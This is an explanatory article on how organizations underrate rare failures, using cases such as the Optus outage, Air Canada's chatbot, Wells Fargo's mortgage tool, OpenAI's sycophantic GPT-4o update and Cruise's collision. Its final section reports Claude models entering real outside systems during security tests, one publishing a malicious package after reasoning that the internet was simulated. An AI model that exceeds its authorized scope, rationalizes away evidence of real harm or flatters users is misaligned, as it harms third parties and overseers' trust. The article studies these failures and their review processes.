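# Why organizations misjudge the severity of rare AI failures

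## What does it mean to misjudge the severity of a rare failure?

Before an organization deploys an AI system, someone usually estimates how much harm it could do. That estimate determines how much testing the system gets, who has to approve it, and how closely people monitor it afterwards. The estimate is hardest to get right for rare failures, because people have little experience to correct it with.

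The problem is older than AI, and a telephone outage illustrates it. On 18 September 2025 the Australian operator Optus had its contractor Nokia prepare a routine upgrade of a firewall, a device that filters network traffic. TelSoc's *News and Events*, a bulletin of an Australian telecommunications society, describes in detail the independent review that Kerry Schott wrote for Optus. Nokia had rated the change "no impact", so no deeper engineering review took place. The engineers then took the equipment out of service without rerouting its traffic. Ordinary calls soon went through by another path, but only 150 of 605 calls to the emergency number, Triple Zero, connected. The fault lasted almost 14 hours. Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* reports two deaths linked to the outage and possible fines of more than A$250 million.

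### The basic terms

*Severity* is the total harm a failure does if it happens, including harm to people outside the organization that runs the system. *Likelihood* is the chance that the failure happens in a given period or number of uses. *Risk* combines the two, most simply by multiplying them. By that measure, a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $10 million equals a certain loss of $10,000 every year, although few managers would treat the two alike. The *tail* is the rare, extreme end of the range of possible losses. Most firewall upgrades cause no losses, but the Optus outage was far out in the tail.

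How far a fault spreads depends on two further quantities. *Exposure* is the number of people or decisions a system touches in a given time. *Detection time* is how long a fault runs before someone notices and stops it. At Optus, the first alerts fired within minutes, but Nokia attributed the first one to the planned work. Customers began reporting the problem at 10:13 a.m., but call-center staff, following a script, did not pass the reports on. According to TelSoc, Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m.

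An *advance classification* (or ex ante classification) is a judgment, made before a system is in use, of the harm it could cause. It usually puts the system in a *risk tier*, one of a few classes set by an organization or a law, each with its own duties. *Under-classification* means placing a system in a lower tier than its real potential for harm warrants, and *over-classification* means placing it in a higher one.

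A severity tier often contains an unstated guess about how quickly someone will notice the failure. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes a *Risk consequence guidance table* for rating what an AI system might do wrong. Its mildest level for stereotyping, labelled "insignificant" in a pilot version, covers cases that are "quickly identified and rectified". An official who picks that level is also predicting that someone will catch the error quickly, which did not happen at Optus.

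### How small losses add up

A simple formula ties these quantities together:

total harm = failure rate per decision × decisions per day × days until detection × loss per failure

In a hypothetical case, an energy supplier uses an AI system to set its customers' monthly payments. The system makes 50,000 decisions a day and gets 1 in 500 wrong, which comes to 100 wrong decisions a day. Each one costs a customer $60. Nobody notices for 200 days. By then the system has made 20,000 wrong decisions, and customers have lost a total of $1.2 million.

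A reviewer who pictures a single failure, a $60 billing error, rates the system's severity as low. That rating would be fair if the same system ran in a small office that makes 50 decisions a day, where errors of $60 each would add up to about $1,200 over the same 200 days. If the system made the original 50,000 decisions a day but a check caught the fault after two days, the damage would be $12,000, still at $60 per failure.

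Because the formula multiplies its factors, an error in any one of them changes the total by the same proportion, and errors in the same direction compound. Someone who estimates each of the four factors at half its true value gets a total one-sixteenth of the correct one, even though no single guess looks absurd.

The Optus figures allow a rough check on the detection term. The engineers split the work over two nights. The review estimated that the gateway would have been locked for about six hours if they had done it in one. At the average rate of calls over the outage, about 195 emergency calls would have failed instead of 455. The actual number would probably have been lower, since fewer people call at night.

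The formula gives an average, so it works poorly when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up a large share of the total. It also requires measuring all harms in a common unit, and there is no agreed way to add deaths to overcharged bills. It is mainly useful because it makes whoever rates a system write down four numbers, when they might otherwise record only an overall impression.

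### Three different errors

People can misjudge the loss from a single failure. A caller whose ordinary call drops has to redial, but someone may die if an emergency call drops. The two failures look much the same on a network diagram, and a planner who has the typical call in mind will greatly underestimate the loss per failure.

Organizations can also misjudge how often failures happen by counting the wrong past events. The six earlier upgrades of this type of firewall in the Optus program had a clean record, but they followed a different procedure. This upgrade involved taking equipment out of service, and none of the earlier ones had.

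The remaining error is to overlook that one fault can affect every user. Suppose two systems each make a million decisions a day and fail, on average, once in 10,000 decisions. System A's failures are independent, so it produces about 100 a day, rarely many more or fewer. System B works perfectly except when a shared component breaks, which happens on average one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. On that day, all million decisions fail. An organization that plans for 100 failures a day would be prepared for system A but not for a million failures in one day from system B.

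Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for other firms' websites, had a failure similar to system B's. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions added duplicate entries to one of the model's input files. The software could hold 200 features (the traits the model uses to make its prediction) and normally held about 60 (Cloudflare, 2025). The faulty file went over the limit, and the software that routes traffic crashed.

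The failure was severe because of how Cloudflare distributed the file. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company releases new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers. It had no such stages for configuration changes, which reached data centers in hundreds of cities at once. An automated test flagged trouble three minutes after the first customer errors, but engineers at first suspected an attack and took almost three hours to stop the bad files. The model itself had done nothing unusual, so a review of only the accuracy of its bot scores would have missed the danger.

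### Accepting a risk, and counting only one's own losses

A costly failure can occur even when an organization estimated the risk correctly, because it may have decided that the benefits were larger or that the fix cost too much. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* separates risk assessment from risk treatment, which is the decision about what to do. If the energy supplier had predicted the $1.2 million loss, weighed it against $5 million in savings and switched the system on, its estimate would have been sound, though one could object to its ethics.

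After a failure, the two cases look the same from outside. Telling them apart requires evidence of what people believed beforehand, which is often missing. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes several severe outages of Amazon's retail site in one week of March 2026. Amazon traced one incident to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The outage was plainly costly, but we can't tell whether anyone had misjudged the danger without knowing what they thought of it in advance.

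To some degree, Cloudflare had chosen speed and the risk that came with it, because its engineers wanted instant updates to keep up with attackers' changing methods. But the company later wrote that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary" and called the missing checks a serious gap. It seems more likely that nobody had properly weighed the risk than that managers had knowingly accepted it.

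An organization can also judge its own loss correctly but leave out everyone else's. Suppose that each wrong bill costs the energy supplier $5 in staff time. Its own loss is then $100,000, and a "low" rating may be accurate for the supplier. The total loss to everyone affected is at least twelve times that.

There is some evidence that this happens on a large scale. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. It sorted both into the same 24 types of risk and checked for matches. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of news. One of the incidents the filings did not cover was a change to Google's search algorithms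 that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

The study measures what companies tell investors, which is only indirect evidence of what they believe. US law bases disclosure on what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a filing can omit a harm that people inside the company fully understood. But the study does show that a rating based on financial risk to the firm would leave out most social harms of this kind.

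Fines and lawsuits can move some of the harm back onto the firm. The Australian communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court, alleging that the company breached two emergency-call obligations on 1,005 occasions. But a penalty that arrives ten months after the outage improves an earlier severity classification only if whoever made the classification anticipated the penalty.

### What one bad outcome proves

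People can be too quick to infer from a disaster that someone made a bad decision. This is partly due to hindsight bias, which leads people who know that an event happened to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) describes the problem this creates for jurors, who have to judge a defendant's precautions while knowing that somebody got hurt.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) measured how hindsight affects judgments about precautions. Some participants decided whether a city should hire bridge tenders for the coming winter, given the chance of a flood. Others acted as jurors after a flood had wrecked the bridge, and judged whether the city should have hired the tenders. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24% of the first group favored hiring them, compared with 56.9% of the second.

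*Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, makes the same complaint about the Optus review. It points out that Schott lists the "no impact" rating as a mistake without asking why it made sense to the person who chose it. Fifteen of the program's eighteen firewall upgrades had already gone well. The complaint is fair, but it addresses whether the engineers were careless and leaves open whether the rating was correct.

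An outcome carries some information, as the law article *Hindsight Evidence* argues, but how much depends on the claim it tests. A single failure can refute "this change will have no impact", because it shows that harm was possible, but not "this happens once in a thousand years", because an event that rare can still happen in any given year. Ratings of severity are therefore easier to disprove than ratings of likelihood.

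Studying only the systems that failed also makes wrong ratings look more common than they are. Suppose that 10,000 systems are rated "low," meaning a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious failure in a year. The rating is right for 9,000 of them, but the other 1,000 have a true chance of 1 in 20. In an average year, the correctly rated systems produce 9 serious failures and the misrated ones produce 50. Someone who reads all 59 incident reports will find a wrong rating behind 85% of them and may conclude that organizations nearly always misjudge the risk, even though only 10% of the ratings were wrong. The reports also leave out the 950 misrated systems that had no serious failure that year.

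Famous cases are an even narrower selection, and can make failures look more severe than they usually are. In the records behind *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), analysts rated 96% of self-driving-car incidents negligible or minor and only three substantial. (They were rating implications for national security, so a low score does not mean that nobody was hurt.) Other gaps in the record have the opposite effect. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents they were involved in. Gibson (2026), in *Reported AI losses understate true risk*, relays a similar warning from Allianz Commercial, which has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells insurance. Nobody knows the total, but even a lower bound would be useful to governments, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident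 monitoring* (2026).

### Errors in the other direction

People can also overestimate a risk, and doing so is not always safe. An Optus engineer isolated a firewall for an upgrade "to err on the side of caution", although that type of firewall did not normally need to come out of service. Isolating it without diverting the traffic cut off emergency calls.

Over-classification usually does less visible damage. An organization may spend months testing a system that could never have hurt anyone, or drop a useful tool because the paperwork costs too much. The error is also harder to detect than under-classification, which may come to light when a system fails and prompts an inquiry. When an over-classified system runs without incident, its managers can reasonably believe that the extra testing is the reason.

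## What went wrong with Air Canada's chatbot and Wells Fargo's mortgage tool?

The terms of the harm formula combined very differently in two well-documented cases. A wrong answer from Air Canada's website chatbot cost one passenger a few hundred dollars. Because of a fault in a mortgage tool, Wells Fargo refused help to hundreds of borrowers who qualified for it, and most of them then lost their homes.

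### The bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to people traveling because of a death in the immediate family, and Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about them. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), reproduces part of the chatbot's reply, which said that a customer who had already traveled could still get the lower rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

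The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the airline's site with the opposite rule, that Air Canada did not accept bereavement requests after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply.

Moffatt bought both tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November, the day before flying home. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until 8 February 2023, when an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative wrote that the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the two sides still could not agree on a refund.

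Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

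Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Another defense, based on the airline's tariff, failed because Air Canada never gave the tribunal a copy of the tariff's terms.

Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This means that a business with a duty of care toward a customer carelessly gave out inaccurate information, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The damages were C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, but Rivers used C$1,630.36, so the award appears to be C$10 too low.)

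### What such a small award can show

The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot used AI at all, although people often cite the case as a ruling about AI. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, for example, states that it established companies' liability for what their AI systems say. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A language model may have generated the incorrect 90-day rule, or an employee may have typed it into a script years earlier. Proofreading the script before launch could have caught the employee's error, but not the language model's.

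The decision also contains nothing about how the airline had rated the chatbot's risks, so the case is not evidence that the airline underrated them. If Moffatt was the only customer who lost money, a "low" rating would have been right.

The case matters mainly because the same liability could arise many times. A scripted chatbot gives the same answer to everyone who asks the same question, and a language model may well repeat its mistakes too. By Rivers's reasoning, every passenger who relied on the wrong answer would have a similar claim. A thousand passengers with losses like Moffatt's would be owed about C$650,000. The actual number of affected passengers is unknown. Few people would pursue C$650 through months of emails and a tribunal, so passengers would bear most of the losses themselves.

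The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, so how far the liability extends depends on whether other judges reason the same way.

### Later rulings on chatbots

On 12 May 2026 a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, held that the answers given by a company's website chatbot were the company's own commercial conduct. The company, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments. On 3 April 2025 a user asked the chatbot whether the firm's two managing doctors, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and its answers to two further questions included specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued and has published the judgment. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes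 the ruling as consistent with the Air Canada decision.

The Hamm judges also considered what the company should have known before launch, which Rivers had not discussed in detail. Aesthetify argued that it could not have foreseen the error because the chatbot drew on the company's own web pages and FAQs, which contained no false claims about the doctors' qualifications. The judges disagreed. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company advertised the specialist titles of its other doctors. A careful operator would therefore have expected the question and realized that the chatbot might invent an answer.

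The judges added that the problem had been easy to fix. After the association's warning letter, the company had the chatbot instructed to respond neutrally to questions containing "Facharzt", the German word for a specialist doctor, and added a filter that blocked the word in its answers. These steps would have been easy to take beforehand, but someone would have had to know which word to block, and judges who already know what went wrong are prone to hindsight bias. Their argument is still fairly strong here because the question was so predictable.

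Aesthetify had to pay the association €260 for the warning letter, but it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the judges had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

In June 2026 another German court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with search results. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defense that users can check the information themselves. ASIS International reports that the judges also found a disclaimer insufficient and issued a temporary injunction. Google said it would appeal.

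Other courts have ruled for the developer. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia dismissed a suit against OpenAI by the American radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely stated that Walters was embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The judge found neither negligence nor actual malice, the ABA Journal reports. The journalist who received the false statement had seen warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes.

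In June 2025, a user in China named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. According to City News Service, the court ruled in January 2026 that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise. Neither side appealed. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault, and are strict about illegal content but more lenient about accuracy.

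The chatbots' purposes may explain part of the difference. Air Canada and Aesthetify used theirs to tell customers about their own services, whereas Walters and Liang sued the developers of general-purpose assistants. The Google ruling doesn't fit this pattern, since AI Overviews cover almost any subject and Google still lost. The cases also arose under four countries' laws, and two of the rulings were still open to appeal, so it is too early to draw a general rule from them. But a company that puts a chatbot on its own website may have to pay for wrong answers.

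The cost of one wrong answer also depends on what the chatbot is allowed to discuss. The Autopian describes a chatbot at a BMW dealership in Toronto that mistakenly offered a customer C$27,162.79 for a car. A sales consultant called moments later to revoke the offer, but the dealership eventually honored it without a court case. The offer was about 42 times the damages in the Air Canada case, though the dealership lost less than the full amount because it got the car.

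### The mortgage tool

American homeowners who fall behind on a mortgage can ask for a loan modification, which changes the terms of the loan to make it more affordable. Wells Fargo used software to help determine who qualified under the rules of a US Treasury relief program and of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from banks. The software overstated one of its inputs, the attorneys' fees for foreclosure. Customers never paid the inflated amounts, but the error made some of them appear ineligible for help.

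Wells Fargo's tool used automated calculation, not machine learning. An employee could in principle have checked the fees by hand, which makes it more striking that the fault lasted so long.

Wells Fargo disclosed the error in a quarterly report on 3 August 2018 (Fortune, 2018), almost three years after correcting it. The disclosure, quoted in *Wells Fargo Error Kicks 400 People Out Of Their Houses* (McIntyre, 2018), covers accounts in foreclosure between 13 April 2010 and 20 October 2015, when the bank corrected the error. About 625 customers qualified for a modification but did not get one, and the bank completed foreclosures in about 400 of those cases. It set aside $8 million for compensation.

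Techdirt's *Wells Fargo Admits 'Computer Glitch' May Have Contributed to 400 Foreclosures* (2018) quotes a spokesperson who cautioned that there was no "clear, direct cause and effect relationship" between the refusals and the foreclosures. The bank had an interest in saying so, but the point is partly right, because some borrowers who receive a modification fall behind again and lose the home anyway. The error therefore probably caused fewer than the 400 foreclosures that followed a wrongful refusal. The number is unlikely to be close to zero, because modifications are meant to help people keep their homes. A better estimate would require knowing how similar borrowers fared after their modifications, which the bank did not disclose.

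### The first count was too low

In August the bank described its review as "substantially completed", though American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes* noted that the bank might pay out more later. On 6 November the bank raised its counts to about 870 customers wrongly refused (up 39%) and about 545 foreclosures (up 36%), as Reints (2018) reported in *A Wells Fargo Error Led to 545 Mistaken Home Foreclosures*.

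The increase came from a wider review, which found related errors in the maximum attorneys' fees that the rules allowed. These errors affected accounts in foreclosure between 15 March 2010 and 30 April 2018, when the bank introduced new controls. *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate* (2018), a page by a law firm that was suing the bank, quotes the new filing that reported them. The filing also changed the date given for the correction of the original error to 2 October 2015. If both dates are right, the bank fixed the original error in 2015, but closely related ones continued for another two and a half years.

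Wells Fargo's August 2018 count of harmed customers was 28% below the one it published in November, even though harm should be much easier to estimate after a failure than before it. The bank no longer had to guess how likely a rare event was. It had its own loan records, it knew about one fault in the tool, and the foreclosures had already happened. But a search for accounts affected by one known error will miss customers harmed by errors nobody has found yet, so first counts of this kind will often be too low.

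The same law firm lists earlier cases in which Wells Fargo's figures rose. The bank's estimate of accounts employees had opened without customers' consent rose from 2.1 million to 3.5 million. Its planned compensation for drivers charged for unneeded car insurance rose from $80 million to $182 million. The firm is suing the bank, so it has reason to select such examples, and examples from one bank don't show how common the pattern is.

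The November count may not have been complete either, since the bank's review was still under way. *Ryder et al v. Wells Fargo* (2021), a class-action complaint, alleged that the bank had wrongly denied trial modifications to more than a thousand people, though no court had established that number.

The $8 million raises a similar problem. It came to an average of $12,800 for each of the original 625 customers, according to WFAE's *Miscalculation By Wells Fargo Costs Customers Their Homes*. Spread over 870 customers, it would be about $9,200 each, and the bank had not said whether it would add to the fund. The sum also measures what the bank expected to pay, which may be far less than its customers lost. Suppose that losing a home cost each household $50,000 in home equity, moving expenses and damaged credit, and that only half of the 545 foreclosures were avoidable. The loss would be about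 $13.6 million, not counting the 325 customers who were refused help but kept their homes.

### Comparing the two failures

| | Air Canada | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per person | C$650.88 | Not known; about 545 people lost a home, though not always because of the error |
| People affected | One known case | About 870 |
| How long the fault ran | Apparently at least 89 days | About five and a half years for the first error, eight for the related ones |
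| Who found it | A customer | The bank, in an internal review |
| Who bore the loss | The passenger, until the airline had to pay 15 months later | The borrowers, with some compensation from the bank years later |

The mortgage tool did not fail often. It produced 870 wrongful refusals over eight years, or about two a week, at a bank that handled a great many troubled mortgages, so the weekly figures would have given little reason to suspect a fault. If the refusals had been evenly spread and the bank had found the errors within 90 days, about 26 customers would have been affected instead of 870. The true number would probably have been higher, because foreclosures in the United States were much more common in 2010 than later, but most of the harm still came from the delay in finding the errors.

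The two errors also differed in how easily a customer could spot them. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and could compare it with the airline's published policy. A borrower whom Wells Fargo wrongly turned down saw only a refusal, just like borrowers who didn't qualify. The miscalculated fee never appeared on a bill, so borrowers had no reason to question it. An organization that relies on complaints to find faults will learn about errors like the chatbot's much sooner than errors like the mortgage tool's.

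Enough small losses could still add up to the bank's $8 million bill. At the exchange rate PYMNTS used, Moffatt's damages were about US$457, so roughly 17,500 passengers would have to lose that much. That is implausible for bereavement fares at one airline, but more plausible for a wrong answer about baggage fees or cancellations, which far more travelers ask about.

There is no public record of how Wells Fargo rated its tool before using it, but a reviewer could easily have underestimated this error. Customers never paid the fee, which was an internal figure, so a mistake in it would have looked harmless to anyone who checked only the fee calculation. The error caused harm in the next step, when the software used the fee to decide who qualified for help. A reviewer today might not examine the tool under an AI policy, since some legal definitions of AI exclude fixed calculations like this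 one.

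## What did reviews find when AI failed despite testing?

Neither Air Canada nor Wells Fargo published what mistakes it had expected its tool to make. Reviews of three later failures include at least some of this information. OpenAI explained why it released a ChatGPT update that flattered users. Lawyers and engineers hired by the robotaxi company Cruise reconstructed a collision and the company's response to it. Anthropic examined four security tests in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations.

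### An update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before launch, automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior "generally looked good". OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem.

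OpenAI did not yet have a release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. It had to weigh good metrics against a vague complaint, and it went ahead with the release because users had responded well. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The good A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed. During training, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the kinds of answers that score well. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery. OpenAI also looked at thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval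 would do well on such a test for the same reason it flattered people. The testers' unease did not depend on those ratings, so it deserved more weight than a single objection would normally get when other results were good.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have known this at the time, because its account does not mention how often testers had complained about updates that turned out to be fine. Ignoring the testers was reasonable if they found something slightly off in every update, but a serious mistake if they rarely complained.

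OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". The change to any single answer may have been subtle, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a million of them had made a harmful decision because of a flattering answer, that would be 500 people. OpenAI published no estimate of the harm, so the severity of the failure remains unclear.

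OpenAI detected the problem quickly, which limited the damage. It had recognized the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

As a result of the review, OpenAI also promised to treat false statements and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. Previously, its blocking safety tests had dealt mostly with malicious users, and it had used its tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and promised to announce even subtle updates.

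### A collision in the wrong category

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian at an intersection in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the collision for Cruise. Exponent's partly redacted analysis accompanies the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

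The car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit the pedestrian at about 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The car stopped within two seconds. An attentive driver would have stayed there to find out what had happened, but the car set off again with her underneath, reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged her about 20 feet.

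After a collision, Cruise's software could keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact was. Pulling over can be safer after a sideswipe, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But the software had lost track of the pedestrian's exact position. It classified the impact as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but an error in its digital map kept the software from recognizing this.

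The car also stopped partly by accident. Because the pedestrian was resisting its movement, one wheel turned at a different speed from the others, and the software stopped the car in response. Dan Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the lawyers' report, writes that the system had attributed the mismatch to a failed wheel sensor. Without that second misreading, the car could have moved as much as 100 feet.

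A test of whether the car could detect pedestrians would probably have missed the fault, because the car correctly identified and tracked the pedestrian until shortly after the Nissan hit her. The fault arose from an unusual combination of circumstances, with a person lying on the ground directly in front of a moving car.

Cruise had little experience of such cases. By its own count, this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later found five pedestrian collisions in Cruise's data, three of which caused injuries (*ODI Resume*, 2025). It gave no dates, so the two counts may cover different periods. Quinn Emanuel did not examine Cruise's safety processes, so its report does not establish whether the designers of the pull-over response had considered that someone might be trapped under the car.

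After the collision, Cruise spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to estimate how often this could happen. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 units of its driving software, estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving a million miles a month would have one such collision every ten months to eight years, and a fleet ten times as large would have one every one to ten months. The upper and lower estimates differ by a factor of ten even though the engineers knew what to look for, and before the collision someone would also have had to think of this failure in order to forecast it.

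Cruise then updated the software. It said that with the new version, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's staff also underrated the collision after it happened. According to Luu, the incident team rated it "Sev-1", the level for minor collisions, at 9:49 p.m. Firefighters had used heavy rescue tools to free the pedestrian nine minutes earlier. The team raised the rating to "Sev-0", the level for serious injuries and deaths, at 11:31 p.m.

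An engineer wrote in Cruise's company chat at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved again after stopping. More than 100 employees learned about the dragging before Cruise met officials later that day. Quinn Emanuel found that the company had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. When city transport, police and fire officials watched the video that afternoon without technical trouble, they noticed the dragging and asked about it.

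Cruise's written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the collision also left out the dragging. A paralegal checked for updates before submitting the ten-day report, but nobody had said these facts needed to be added. Cruise included the dragging in its 30-day report.

Early news stories had wrongly blamed Cruise for the first impact, and its executives were preoccupied with correcting them. According to Cruise's lawyers, this "myopic focus" led the company to talk about the Nissan and leave out other important facts. Executives thought of the event as a collision that another driver had caused, which was true of the first impact but had nothing to do with why the Cruise car then drove on.

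On 3 October the safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, said no. The company did not have an estimate of how often the failure might recur until more than three weeks later. If the fleet drove another million miles in that time, the chance of another such collision was roughly 1% to 10%, based on the estimate in the recall filing.

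California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had gone out of business.

### Security tests that were not isolated

AI companies test how well their models can hack so that they know what safeguards the models need. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of information hidden on another machine. Anthropic runs these tests without its usual cybersecurity safeguards to find out what the model can do without them. This is safe only if the test environment is sealed off from the outside world.

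Claude models entered real outside systems during four cybersecurity exercises built by Anthropic's partner Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered three of the incidents, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) added a fourth, from January.

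According to the July account, nobody had treated the exercises as dangerous because a test environment that contains only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". That judgment was sound only if the environment was closed off from the internet, and neither company had discovered that it was open. Anthropic acknowledged that careful checks of every internet route beforehand, or live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

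In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense.

The consequences were real but limited. In the case whose impact Anthropic considered most serious as of July, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public repository, and the package ran on 15 real systems before the repository removed it less than an hour later. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed anything. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on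 21 July, so the January incident went undetected for about seven months.

The first count of incidents was too low, as it was at Wells Fargo. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 test runs but missed another set of runs that also had internet access. The company found the fourth incident in that set in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

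The July search had found six runs in which a model entered outside systems, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate probably understates the danger of an open connection, perhaps by a lot, because the search included every run in which a model *could* have reached the internet, not just those in which the connection was actually open.

### How the models treated contrary evidence

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test setup, judging the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been wrongly told that they were offline, so they could arguably be excused for mistaking real systems for part of the exercise.

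By September the company had changed its view and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It now said the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, by continuing to pursue their task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026, which was correct. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

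The researchers also restarted the model from various points in the transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was not a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that correcting the false statement about internet access might not have prevented the attack, although closing the connection would have.

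The other two models Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model first concluded that it was working inside a copy of the entire internet, then realized its mistake and stopped.

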